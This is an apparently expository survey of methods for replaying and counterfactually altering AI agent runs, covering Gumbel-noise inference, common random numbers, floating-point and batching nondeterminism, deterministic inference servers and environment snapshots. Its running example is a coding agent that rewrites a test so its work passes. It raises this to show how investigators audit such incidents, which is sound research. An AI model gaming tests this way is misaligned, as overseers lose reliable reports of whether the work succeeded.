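1. Draw a value for the winning total. If the scores are log probabilities, this value follows the same standard Gumbel distribution whichever token won.
2. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log probability, but allow only values below the winning total.
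3. Subtract each token's log probability from its total. What remains is a set of noise values that would have produced the observed token.

Each repetition gives another set of values the noise could have had. Repeating the procedure many times for the choice between a, b and c would reproduce the split of 40%, 13.8% and 46.2%. If the altered text is longer than the original, the procedure draws fresh noise for the extra tokens.

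The paper used this to look for side effects of editing a model. One edit changed GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. The original model continued 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences, most of them unrelated to the Louvre, and the edited model then continued the same openings with the inferred noise. The two sets of continuations differed by 10 to 15% in edit distance, whereas a perfectly targeted edit would have left nearly all of the text unchanged. This editing technique was the most precise in the study. With the same noise, the edited model named Rome in 54.6% of 75 sentences where the original had placed the Louvre in Paris, and still named Paris in the rest.

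Replaying an agent's run may require both recorded and inferred noise. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that configures a 5G base station from a plain-text request and then reports on the network's performance. An operator might ask what the report would have said if the request had specified a different number of users. The agent's Gumbel noise is recorded, but the radio network's randomness is not. Farzaneh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to infer that randomness from the observed performance, then ran a simplified simulator of the radio network with the inferred values.

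OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 300 pairs of requests. A detailed simulator replaced the real network, so that rerunning it with the same seed would give a true answer. In 100 test cases, a judge model compared candidate reports with the true one. It rated the report from the paper's method closest in 92 cases and the one from a fresh run of the detailed simulator closest in 8. The average error in predicted data throughput was 0.15 for the paper's method and 0.28 for the fresh run. Knowing what happened the first time therefore helped more than using the more accurate simulator. However, the true answer depends on how the detailed simulator assigns random numbers to events, because it is itself a same-seed rerun.

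One can even infer noise for text that no model wrote. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) did this with students' summaries to produce improved versions that stayed close to the originals. Adding the inferred noise to a prompted Llama model raised the similarity to the original from 0.31 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise was useful even though no sampling had produced the students' summaries, and McNichols and colleagues call the Gumbel-max model "a modeling choice rather than a discovered structure".

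### Keeping the choices lined up

So far, each choice in the altered run has had a counterpart in the original. But suppose the altered agent begins a message with an extra word. If the sampler takes its random numbers in order from one sequence, each later choice uses the number that the original run used for the choice after it. Because the numbers are independent, reusing the seed then matches the noise between corresponding choices no better than a new seed would.

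This problem is well known in epidemic simulation. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates it with a vaccine that has no effect. The program draws one additional random number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine works, which shifts every later draw by one or more places. People then get different incubation periods, contacts and recovery times, even though the vaccine changed nobody's risk. A naive comparison with a run without vaccination would attribute these differences to the vaccine.

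Modellers reuse random numbers mainly to save computing time, a technique known as common random numbers. With M pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated average effect is

(Var(Y_t) + Var(Y_c) − 2 Cov(Y_t, Y_c)) / M.

The covariance measures how far the two outcomes in a pair move together, and it is zero when the noise is independent. For the coding agent's rates of 30% and 10%, the two variances are 0.21 and 0.09, so the total with independent noise is 0.30. If the agent with the sentence rewrites the test in every run where it would do so without the sentence, the covariance is 0.07 and the total falls to 0.16, so about half as many pairs give the same precision. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, needed less than a tenth as many simulations in some applications after aligning the random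 numbers.

Estimating an average effect takes more runs with a poor coupling, but the average comes out the same. For a claim about one particular run, the coupling determines the answer.

An older remedy is to give each type of event its own stream of random numbers, so that an extra infection doesn't disturb the births. Within a type, the numbers can still shift. Buffalo and colleagues instead compute each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event, such as "person 12 meets person 40 on day 3":

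U_e = g(seed, label of event e).

Execution invariance means that an event's random number depends on what the event is, not on how many draws came before it. Events that occur in only one of the two runs, such as the birth of a child to someone the vaccine saved, have no counterpart in the other.

For an agent, the obvious label is a position, such as the message number and the token number within that message. Suppose that in the original run the agent reads a file in message 1, which has 40 tokens, and edits the test in message 2. With one draw per token, the edit begins as follows.

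| | One sequential stream | Noise indexed by message and position |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | draw 41 | message 2, draw 1 |
| Message 1 has one extra token | draw 42 | message 2, draw 1 |
| An extra tool call of 30 tokens comes before the edit | draw 71 | message 3, draw 1 |

Indexing by position keeps a longer message from shifting the noise used for the next one. It doesn't help within the message that grew, and it fails when the agent inserts a whole tool call. A label such as "the decision to edit the test" would still match after either change, but someone has to define it, and free text isn't already divided into such events. Labels are easier to define in an epidemic model, because its programmer has already listed the people and the things that can happen to them.

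Chatzi and colleagues solve part of the problem. They point out that reusing the seed is not enough when part of the original answer becomes input, because generation then starts at a different place. Their method resumes with the noise that belongs to the step after the edit, however long the replacement is. When they deleted the word "trusty" from the first sentence of the Lyra story, the rest stayed the same until the last few words. But the method can realign the noise only around the experimenter's edit, so if the model later adds a word, the noise shifts relative to the text.

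### Comparing meanings instead of tokens

Even perfectly aligned noise can preserve the token an agent chose rather than the meaning of its choice. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe a text game in which an agent meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Noise that favoured the token "2" in the woods will favour it again in the jungle, so the token-level answer makes a cautious agent more likely to face the lion.

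Pona and colleagues add a variable Y for the meaning of an action, such as cautious or courageous. Their method has three steps.

1. Infer the noise behind the observed meaning, here "cautious", and ignore the token.
2. Use that noise to obtain a distribution over meanings in the altered situation.
3. Weight the actions available there by how well they fit those meanings.

In the jungle, this raises the probability of the two cautious options. The categories can come from human experts or from another language model. The method needs only samples from the agent's model, so it also works when nobody can see the scores or the noise.

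One test changed GPT2-XL's internal activity so that it would write biographies of women instead of men. Over 250 biographies, the person's most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with the paper's method and in 40% with token-level noise. A second test changed the last token of a prompt and tracked the emotion in the continuation. For GPT2-XL, the emotion changed in 2% of cases with the paper's method and in 32% with token-level noise. For a small Llama model, it changed in 5% and 37%. The advantage was smaller when a language model had to find the categories itself, at 27% against 54% and 41% against 67%.

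These figures show that the method preserves the chosen category, as it was designed to, but not that the preserved category is the right answer. If a change to the model really would have turned a surgeon into a nurse, a method that keeps the surgeon hides an effect that an investigator might want to know about. The result also depends heavily on the choice of categories. An investigator who sorts actions by caution will find that caution carries over, while one who sorts them by physical effort may get a different action.

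The method also still involves a coupling, since someone has to specify how noise turns into a meaning. Pona and colleagues acknowledge that it infers outcomes for groups of actions rather than for individual ones. It is therefore best suited to predicting what an agent with similar tendencies would do. It is less suited to determining what this program would have done on this occasion, because it gives up the main advantage of a replay, which is being able to run the program and look. If the program picks option 2 and faces the lion when run with its recorded noise, then that is what it would have done, however odd the reason.

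### A fact about the program, or an accident of engineering?

On one view, none of this is a problem for exact replay, because the agent that ran consisted of particular weights, a particular sampler, a particular random generator and the particular code that connected them. Someone who asks what that agent would have done without the sentence about review is asking about an agent with that sampler, so other samplers are no more relevant than other weights.

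This view also changes what counts as misalignment. In an epidemic model, the program stands in for a population, and an extra random draw in the program doesn't affect when real people recover. Buffalo and colleagues are therefore right to call the resulting shift in later random numbers a mismatch between the program and what it represents. An agent doesn't represent anything else in this way. If it ran with one sequential stream, an extra word would have shifted all its later random numbers, so a faithful replay must include the shift. Rerunning it with noise indexed by position would show what a different program would have done. An engineer who wants both a faithful replay and aligned choices has to build the indexing into the agent before the original run.

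The other view is that such an answer is true but hardly worth having. The order of tokens in a vocabulary is a by-product of how someone built it, and renumbering the tokens would change the answer from b to c while leaving every probability the same. Training adjusts the probabilities but not which random number goes with which token. If two companies run the same weights with different samplers, one may find that the sentence caused the rewrite and the other that it did not. It would be strange to say that their agents differ in any way a user or regulator should care about, and for the same reason it is doubtful that the difference could bear on an agent's goals.

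Each view seems right for a different question. The recorded sampler is the correct one for an inquiry into a particular incident, because it is part of what happened. But a claim about the model should not depend on that sampler, since people will apply the claim to other deployments.

How much the choice of sampler matters depends on the probabilities. In the example with a, b and c, the probabilities alone allow anything from 0 to 40% for a, 0 to 60% for b and 0 to 100% for c. But if the altered run had given c a probability of 0.99, every possible coupling would put c at 98% or more. An alteration that makes one action nearly certain therefore has much the same effect under any sampler, while the results of evenly balanced choices can vary widely between samplers. Over a long run, differences in a few balanced choices near the start may be enough to change the outcome. To check for this,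 an investigator can take several other samplers, infer noise for each that would have produced the original text, and repeat the altered replay with each of them.

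## Floating-point arithmetic and batching

Reusing the random numbers reproduces a run only if the sampler also receives the same probabilities. These can differ even when the weights and the text are fixed, because of rounding and the way servers process several users' requests together. As a result, the same model with the same text and seed often produces different tokens, even at temperature 0, where the random numbers have no effect.

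### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains the consequences using a format with three decimal digits. This format can hold both 1230 and 23.4, but their sum, 1253.4, has too many digits, so the computer rounds it to 1250.

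Because the computer rounds after every addition, the result can depend on the order. In ordinary arithmetic, 1230 + 4 + 4 + 4 is 1242. With three digits, two ways of grouping the same numbers give two answers:

| Grouping | First steps | Last step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((1230 + 4) + 4) + 4 | 1234 rounds to 1230, twice | 1234 rounds to 1230 | 1230 |
| (1230 + 4) + (4 + 4) | 1234 rounds to 1230, and 4 + 4 = 8 | 1238 rounds to 1240 | 1240 |

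In the first grouping, each 4 is added separately and is too small to change the rounded result. The second grouping adds two 4s together first, and their sum is large enough to change it.

The example is close to practice. Many language models use the bfloat16 format, which keeps only between two and three decimal digits, although the hardware usually carries more digits while adding. Thinking Machines Lab added eight ordinary floating-point numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all very close to zero. A language model computes sums with thousands of terms in every layer, so even a small change in grouping gives slightly different scores at the end.

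### How other users' requests enter the calculation

A common explanation for why the order of addition would change between two runs of the same program is parallel hardware. Most language models run on GPUs, processors that divide a sum among many cores. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core finishes first.

Thinking Machines Lab showed that this explanation is wrong for text generation. The forward pass, the calculation that turns a text into scores for the next token, normally contains no operation that works this way. The lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore give the same answers.

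To keep the GPU busy, a server processes many requests together in a batch, but a user controls only one of them. Kernels, the programs that carry out the individual operations, divide up their sums according to the batch's size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds up a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it between two parts of the GPU and computes (a + b) + (c + d), because otherwise one part would be idle. If there are four rows, both parts are busy without splitting any, and the kernel adds each row from left to right. With the numbers in the table above, the row would give 1240 when alone and 1230 in a batch of four.

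The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so it is effectively random to any one user, even though every step on the server is deterministic. The server lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's numerical result does not depend on the other requests in its batch. In Rubin's terms, this dependence is interference between units, since one unit's outcome depends on what happens to others.

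Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They first diverged at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

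Two of these answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. An unedited replay on such a server would usually fail to reproduce the original answer, even if the researcher restored everything about the request.

Mixture-of-experts models can depend on the batch in another way. Each layer contains many sub-networks called experts, and a routing step sends each token to a few of them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that routing and capacity limits can make a token's experts depend on what else the server is processing. If an expert accepts only so many tokens at once, another request may take the last place, and different weights then process our token. This is a much larger change than a rounding difference, and a fixed order of addition would not prevent it. Not every deployment has such limits. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and all 1,000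 of its answers became identical once Thinking Machines Lab made the kernels batch-invariant.

Replay can change the order of addition even when the server is handling no other requests. While a model writes a message, the server computes intermediate results one token at a time and stores them in the key-value cache. A researcher who restores a text from the middle of a message submits all of it at once, so the server computes these results in large blocks and may group the sums differently. Thinking Machines Lab therefore requires its attention kernel to do more than give the same result regardless of other requests. The kernel must also use the same order of addition for the 1,000th token whether the other 999 are already in the cache or arrive with it.

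### When a rounding difference changes a token

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the sampler only picks the leading token. In Gumbel-max sampling, Karvonen and colleagues write the noise-adjusted score of token i as

z_i = s_i + τ g_i,

where s_i is the model's score, τ the temperature and g_i the noise. Suppose that token a leads, and that a different order of addition changes its score by e_a and the score of another token b by e_b. Token b overtakes a only if

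e_b − e_a > z_a − z_b.

The right-hand side is smallest for the runner-up, so the choice stays the same unless rounding shifts two scores relative to each other by more than the gap between the two leading noise-adjusted scores. In the earlier example with tokens a, b and c, the leading totals were 0.31 and −1.00, so a rounding difference of 0.01 would not change the token. If they had been 0.310 and 0.305, the same difference could have changed it. At temperature 0 there is no noise term, and only the gap between the model's two highest scores matters. With inverse-CDF sampling, rounding can change the token only when the random number falls very close to a boundary between two segments.

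In the simple case of two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p at temperature 1, a small relative shift d changes the choice with a probability of about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.01, that is 1 in 400 when the tokens are equally likely and about 1 in 10,000 when one has a probability of 99%. Evenly balanced choices are also the most sensitive to the choice of sampler.

Many samplers filter out all but the most likely tokens before they pick one, so a tiny change in probability from rounding can also push a token across the cut-off. When Karvonen and colleagues recomputed the scores for texts generated by Llama 3.1 8B on the same type of GPU, about 4 tokens in 10,000 no longer passed the filter.

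### Divergence over long outputs

An agent's run may contain tens of thousands of tokens, so a change that is rare for any one token becomes likely somewhere in the run. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, the probability that a run of n tokens stays the same is 0.9999^n.

| Length of run in tokens | Chance that no token changes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
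| 100,000 | 0.005% |

Results in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) suggest that 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable rate for some workloads and far too low for others. The system recomputes each token with a fixed order of addition and corrects the output if the recomputed token differs. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with 4,096 requests per workload, it made 96 corrections in roughly 800,000 tokens on ordinary chat prompts, or about one in 8,500. On long scientific articles, it made 3,351 corrections in a similar number of tokens, or about one in 240. On one set of synthetic prompts, it made none in about a million tokens.

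The independence assumption is also unrealistic. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 attempts produced the same first 102 tokens, and then 8 of them diverged at the same word. The risk of a change is concentrated where the top candidate tokens are nearly tied, so some runs will replay perfectly every time and others almost never will.

Once the two texts differ, they rarely match again. Gond and colleagues ran 350 chat requests one at a time and then again on a server with varying batches, generating 512 tokens for each request. Typically the first few hundred tokens were the same, and some outputs matched completely. But after the first differing token, the next run of matching tokens was close to zero in length for most requests. They compared the texts position by position, so one extra word could make everything after it count as different, even if the meaning stayed the same.

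A changed token may make no difference to an agent's task, as when "Queens, New York" becomes "New York City" and both are correct, or it may change what the agent does next. If the change leads the coding agent to open a different file, the agent may never reach the test it rewrote in the original run. A researcher who had removed the sentence about review would then see the agent behave well and might credit the removal, when the real cause was another user's request.

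### Making kernels batch-invariant

The simplest remedy is to process one request at a time. Shah's local model replayed exactly in roughly this setting. One-at-a-time processing may be good enough for a small study, but it would waste most of a commercial server's capacity. The original run has to be processed this way too, because replaying a run from a busy server on an idle one changes the batch size, which changes the order of addition.

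Thinking Machines Lab kept the batches and rewrote the kernels so that each kernel always adds numbers in the same order. Only three kinds of operation in the forward pass needed this change, because the others don't add up long lists of numbers.

- Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token. The new kernel gives each list to a single core, which adds it up alone. If there are fewer lists than cores, some cores stay idle.
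- Matrix multiplication accounts for much of the work. Ordinary libraries switch between methods depending on the shapes of the matrices, and with small batches they often split each sum among several cores. The new kernel uses one method for every shape. The lab measured a loss of about 20% in speed compared with the standard library.
- Attention combines information from all the earlier tokens. With a long text and a small batch, a single core would take too long, so the kernel has to split the sum. Ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces to suit the load, for example four pieces of 250 for 1,000 tokens. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, which gives three of 256 and one of 232 whatever the load.

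To measure the overall slowdown, the lab had a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, write 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving library, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced this to 42, still 61.5% longer than the standard version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a lower average slowdown, 34.35%, for SGLang, another open-source serving library, which builds on the same kernels.

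The slowdown depends heavily on the workload and the hardware. In one comparison by Gond and colleagues, the batch-invariant matrix multiplication reached 194 trillion operations a second, against 527 trillion for the standard library, a loss of 63% rather than 20%. They also showed that a single request for deterministic output slows the whole batch. A server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415.

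New kernels can also reintroduce the problem. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined published kernels that AI agents had written. Of the 83 for which batching was relevant, 19 broke batch invariance. Ordinary tests miss this because they accept any result within a small tolerance of the correct one. When Bao and colleagues added batch-invariance checks to the agents' workflow, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept most of their speed.

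### Checking tokens afterwards, or padding the batch

Two other methods leave most of the fast kernels unchanged. Both rely on the fact that these kernels generally change their order of addition only when the shape of the batch changes. If the shape stays the same, a request gets the same result regardless of its position in the batch or the other requests in it.

LLM-42 lets the server generate tokens in the ordinary way and checks them afterwards.

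1. The server produces a stretch of candidate tokens, usually 32 to 64, in whatever batches happen to form.
2. It then computes the scores for all of these positions again in a batch of fixed shape, so that the order of addition is always the same.
3. If the two versions agree, it releases the tokens.
4. If they disagree somewhere, it keeps the tokens before that point, takes the token from the second calculation, discards the rest and continues from there.
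5. In either case, it overwrites the cached intermediate results with those from the second calculation. Otherwise small differences in the cache could affect later tokens.

The second calculation takes little time because the candidates already exist and the GPU can process them in parallel, whereas it has to generate them one after another. Most of the overhead comes from discarding tokens. The server had to generate 6.81% more tokens in total with stretches of 32 tokens, and 46.41% more with stretches of 256. Checking short stretches from several requests together reduces both kinds of overhead. In the test with 11 requests, only one of which required deterministic output, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, more than twice as many as the server with batch-invariant kernels. The advantage shrinks if every request has to be deterministic, and on chat prompts LLM-42 was 6% slower than SGLang's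 deterministic mode.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the shape constant from the beginning. It reads each prompt separately, so other requests can't affect that stage. While generating, it always runs a batch of the same size (256 slots in their tests) and fills empty slots with dummy tokens. It also stops the attention kernel from splitting sums during generation. Finally, it ties the random numbers to the request instead of its slot, so they stay the same if the request moves to another slot.

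In the CoRun paper's tests, the system produced between 15% and 324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But it processes prompts one at a time, so when 256 requests arrived together, it spent the first 30 seconds on prompts before starting the main phase of generation. It also wastes computation when few requests are active. With a single request, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels when the batch had more than 64 slots. A researcher replaying one agent would have only one active request, so a small batch or no batching would work better.

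Zhao and colleagues prove that the output cannot depend on other requests if the kernels behave as described. They also tested three large models by running 32 prompts both alone and in a batch of 32. The tokens and their probabilities were identical in both cases. The outputs had at most eight tokens, which is very short for an agent. Still, identical probabilities are stronger evidence than identical tokens, because a rounding difference would normally change the probabilities long before it changed a token.

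LLM-42 and CoRun allow the server to add numbers in one order when reading a prompt and another when generating text, a difference that batch-invariant kernels can avoid. The difference does no harm if a replay starts at the beginning of a message, because the original run also submitted the history as a prompt at that point. But if the replay starts in the middle of a message, tokens that the model originally generated become part of the prompt, and neither method guarantees an exact replay. The researcher could avoid this by restarting from the beginning of the message and having the model regenerate it up to the chosen token.

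### Changes of hardware, kernel and version

None of these remedies keeps the arithmetic the same on a different machine. CoRun's guarantee applies only when the hardware, software, number format and division of the model among GPUs stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab likewise notes that a different GPU or software version may return different values, even though each setup returns the same values every time.

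*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) describes servers that save memory by storing a model's numbers as 8-bit integers. Integer addition is exact, so the order of addition does not affect the sum. But the kernel then multiplies the sum by scaling factors and rounds the result. Two common kernels do these multiplications slightly differently, and vLLM uses one or the other depending on the hardware. In an earlier study, researchers swapped one kernel for the other and changed nothing else. Each kernel reproduced its own output exactly, but none of the generated texts matched between the two.

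Chen avoids the problem by allowing only powers of two as scaling factors. Multiplying by a power of two changes a number's exponent but not its digits, so there is no rounding to make the two kernels' results differ. With these factors, the kernels gave identical output on all eight test prompts for models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, compared with none under the usual factors. The models' average ability to predict text changed by less than half a percent. This solves the problem for one number format and one pair of kernels on a single type of GPU. It also changes the stored weights slightly, so a researcher would have to prepare the model before the original run.

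Karvonen and colleagues measured how closely outputs agree when the machine changes, in order to check whether a company that hosts a model runs the version it advertises. They took text that one machine had written, recomputed the scores on another, added the noise from the same seed, and counted how often the second machine would have picked the same token. They collected up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts at temperature 1. The second machine always used vLLM on an Nvidia H200 GPU.

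| How the text was generated | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM on one H200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| vLLM on an older A100 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| vLLM on four H200s | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| A different library on one H200 | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| vLLM on one H200, wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The last row is the baseline for judging the others. Even with the wrong seed, most tokens match, because the next token is often nearly certain whatever the noise. The noise therefore affects at most about a quarter of the tokens. For the third model, the wrong seed already gives 85% agreement, so reaching 95% with the correct seed is only two-thirds of the possible improvement. This model's sensitivity is plausibly due to its mixture of experts, since routing also depends on comparing scores and a rounding difference can send a token to different experts.

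These percentages are more favourable than those a replay would produce. The second machine reads the original text at every step, so one mismatch does not affect the next token. In a replay, the model continues from its own output. If one token in a hundred differs, the replay will usually diverge from the original run within a few hundred tokens. Designs that compare many repeated runs can tolerate this divergence, but it rules out a claim about one particular run.

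The method is still useful for someone who wants to replay a run, because it shows the gap between the two leading scores at each token. A researcher can feed in the recorded text, list the tokens where the two scores nearly tied, and see whether the agent's important decisions depended on any of them.

### What serving software and hosted services offer in late 2026

Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves now have the tools to get reproducible results. vLLM's *Reproducibility* explains that vLLM gives up reproducibility for speed by default. An earlier edition described reproducible results from a live server as almost impossible. The current edition offers batch invariance as the way to get them, provided the hardware and vLLM version stay the same.

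vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as a beta. It works on recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors, and the developers have checked it on several dozen models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Users can set a seed for each request and a temperature above 0. The developers' checks include a comparison between reading a text and generating it, which matters for replays that start in the middle of a message. They left this comparison out for one of the models on the list, so a researcher should not assume that it holds for all of them.

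SGLang has a similar mode, which users turn on when they start the server. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, a seed in a request takes effect even without this mode. That could mislead a researcher, because the seed then fixes the noise while the order of addition still varies with the traffic. If the mode is on and the user gives no seed, SGLang uses 42 for every request, so anyone who wants varied runs needs to choose different seeds and record them.

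Companies that host their own models promise much less. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in late 2023, which its *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes as a "best effort". Each response includes a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when OpenAI alters the numerical set-up of its servers, which it expected to do a few times a year. If the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all match, outputs should "mostly be identical". Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers OpenAI models on the company's Azure service, calls some variation "currently not uncommon" even when all three match. Researchers can therefore use a changed fingerprint as a sign that a replay may not be exact, but they can't rely on a matching fingerprint to prove that it is.

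Even this limited control may be disappearing. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. Setting the temperature to 0 is no substitute, because some hosted models don't let users set it and, as the Feynman test shows, temperature 0 is not enough to make outputs repeatable.

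Hosting companies can also run the same open-weight model with different set-ups. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 to five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the reference model, while other companies' answers differed more. Two of the companies used an older template with a different system prompt, so the model received text that the user might not expect. A researcher who recorded a run with one company and replayed it with another could change the input without noticing.

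So an outside researcher generally cannot make an exact replay with a hosted model, or confirm that a replay was exact. The company could do both, since it controls the kernels, the batches and the random numbers, and it could offer a deterministic mode at a higher price. Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 with this selective use of determinism in mind, and they mention safety audits as one case that needs exact repetition.

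Companies also shut down hosted models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates for its models and products. On June 2, 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would remove several older image models from its API on December 1. After a shutdown, only the company can replay the model's runs, and only if it has kept the weights and a working copy of the software that served them.

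## Restoring the environment and checking the restoration

Reproducible arithmetic gives the same tokens only if the model's input is the same, and much of an agent's input comes from its environment. When the coding agent runs the tests, the output depends on the files on disk, the installed packages and sometimes the time of day. If one line of that output differs, so does the model's next input.

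### What an executable state contains

The executable state is everything needed to continue a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide it into the state of the environment, such as files and databases, and the state of the running processes, such as open files and random streams. Besides the model and its conversation history, the coding agent's executable state includes the following.

| Part | Example | What can go wrong without it |
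|---|---|---|
| Files | edited code, installed packages, temporary files | the tests run on the wrong version of the code |
| Processes | an open Python session and its variables | a variable the agent set earlier no longer exists |
| Clocks | the time at which the run took place | a login that worked before has expired |
| Caches | modules or data already in memory | a program keeps using an old version of a file |
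| Tool state | login tokens, the current directory | a command acts on the wrong account or folder |
| Random streams | the position of each generator | a tool that fails at random fails at a different call |

These parts depend on one another. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a system restores only some of them. If it rolls back the files but not the processes, a running program's memory still holds file contents that no longer exist. If it rolls back only the processes, their memory refers to files that have since changed.

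Caches can make a restoration fail silently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps such as email and payments, but AppWorld kept using the databases it already had in memory. It reported no error, and they noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one.

Altering the run can also make parts of the restored state inconsistent with each other. For example, if an agent breaks a file and a researcher deletes the mistake from the conversation history without repairing the file, the agent faces a situation that no real run would have produced. The researcher can either repair the file too or restore the run to a point before the mistake.

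### Snapshots, re-execution and playback

A snapshot copies the files and the memory of the running processes at a chosen moment. Dong and colleagues found that one step of a coding agent changes, on average, about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files, so their system, DeltaBox, stores only the changes. It restores a state in 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 and 644 milliseconds for two systems that snapshot a whole virtual machine. But a snapshot can't restore anything it doesn't cover, such as the other end of a network connection, which is on someone else's computer. DeltaBox has to keep the agent's connection to the model outside the part it copies.

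Re-executing the prefix means starting from a fresh environment and running all the recorded commands again, without the model. This can rebuild things that nobody thought to save, but it is slow. In a baseline that Dong and colleagues measured, a restore took 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent repeating earlier actions and most of the rest restarting the agent. Re-execution also works only if every command has the same effect the second time.

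That assumption seems safe for ordinary programming tasks. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) re-executed 11,702 commands to create 708 branches from the runs of agents fixing real software bugs. It compared return codes, the numbers with which commands report success or failure, and found one mismatch. Return codes are a coarse measure, however, because a command's output can change while its return code stays the same, as happens when `date` is run on different days.

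*Who&When Pro*, a benchmark for finding the causes of agents' failures, uses prefix replay. It replays the first part of a successful run, injects an error, and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs whose outcome changed from success to failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each labelled with the step and the agent responsible.

Those labels are better evidence than a judge's opinion of a transcript, but some may be wrong. If the agent samples afresh after the injected error, some runs would have failed even without the error, and keeping only the failures makes such runs a larger share of the data. Unedited continuations from the same point would show how often the agent fails without the error.

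Two replays can execute the same commands and still reach different states if a command's effect depends on chance, so checking that the commands match is not enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss a study in which Min and colleagues rebuilt AppWorld states at 590 points by re-executing recorded code. Min's team confirmed that both arms of each comparison used the same task and code, but not that the arms reached the same state.

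Playback returns recorded outputs instead of executing anything. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision, then returns the outputs in order, so the program's third call to a tool receives the third recorded result. This is faithful as long as each output depends only on the recorded input, but the output of a tool that reads a clock or a database also depends on the time or the database's contents.

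Playing back every result, including the model's, always reproduces the log, but it provides no evidence about the agent because the agent never runs. Chawla and Koul showed the same limitation for tools. They made 192 small changes to the code of safety checks that blocked six recorded unsafe actions, such as an excessive refund. Tests that played back everything detected none of the changes, while tests that ran the tool live detected 51, including every change that let a recorded unsafe action through.

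### When the recording runs out

Suppose the coding agent opened the test file in the original run but asks for a list of recent changes in the altered run. The log has no output for that command. If a command does appear in the log, its recorded output may still be wrong for the altered run. For example, if the agent has repaired the code before running the tests, the log only has test results for the unrepaired code.

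Gonuguntla measured how quickly this happens when a different model takes over partway through a run. She switched between Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, and compared each switch with a branch that kept the original model. When the switch came 30% of the way through, the first command differed in 74% of branches that switched to the larger model and 77% of those that switched to the smaller one. In the corresponding branches without a switch, it differed in 35% and 6%, mostly because of nondeterministic inference. After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the remaining logged states still applied.

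Deleting one sentence is a much smaller change than replacing the model, so the coding agent might follow its log for longer after a deletion. But the most interesting altered runs are those in which the agent does something different, and the log has no recorded results for those new actions.

An evaluator can fall back on other logs, but this worked badly in Gonuguntla's test. She predicted the result of each switch from the new model's own earlier run on the same task. Since nearly all runs failed, predicting failure was usually correct. But her predictions missed all three real successes, and the only two successes she predicted did not happen.

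The system in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restarts the agent, returns recorded results up to a chosen point, and then runs the model and tools live. It stops if any request during playback differs from the recorded one. On 536 failed web tasks, this method reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for complete reruns. All three attempts reproduced the failure on 52% of the tasks, compared with 41% for complete reruns.

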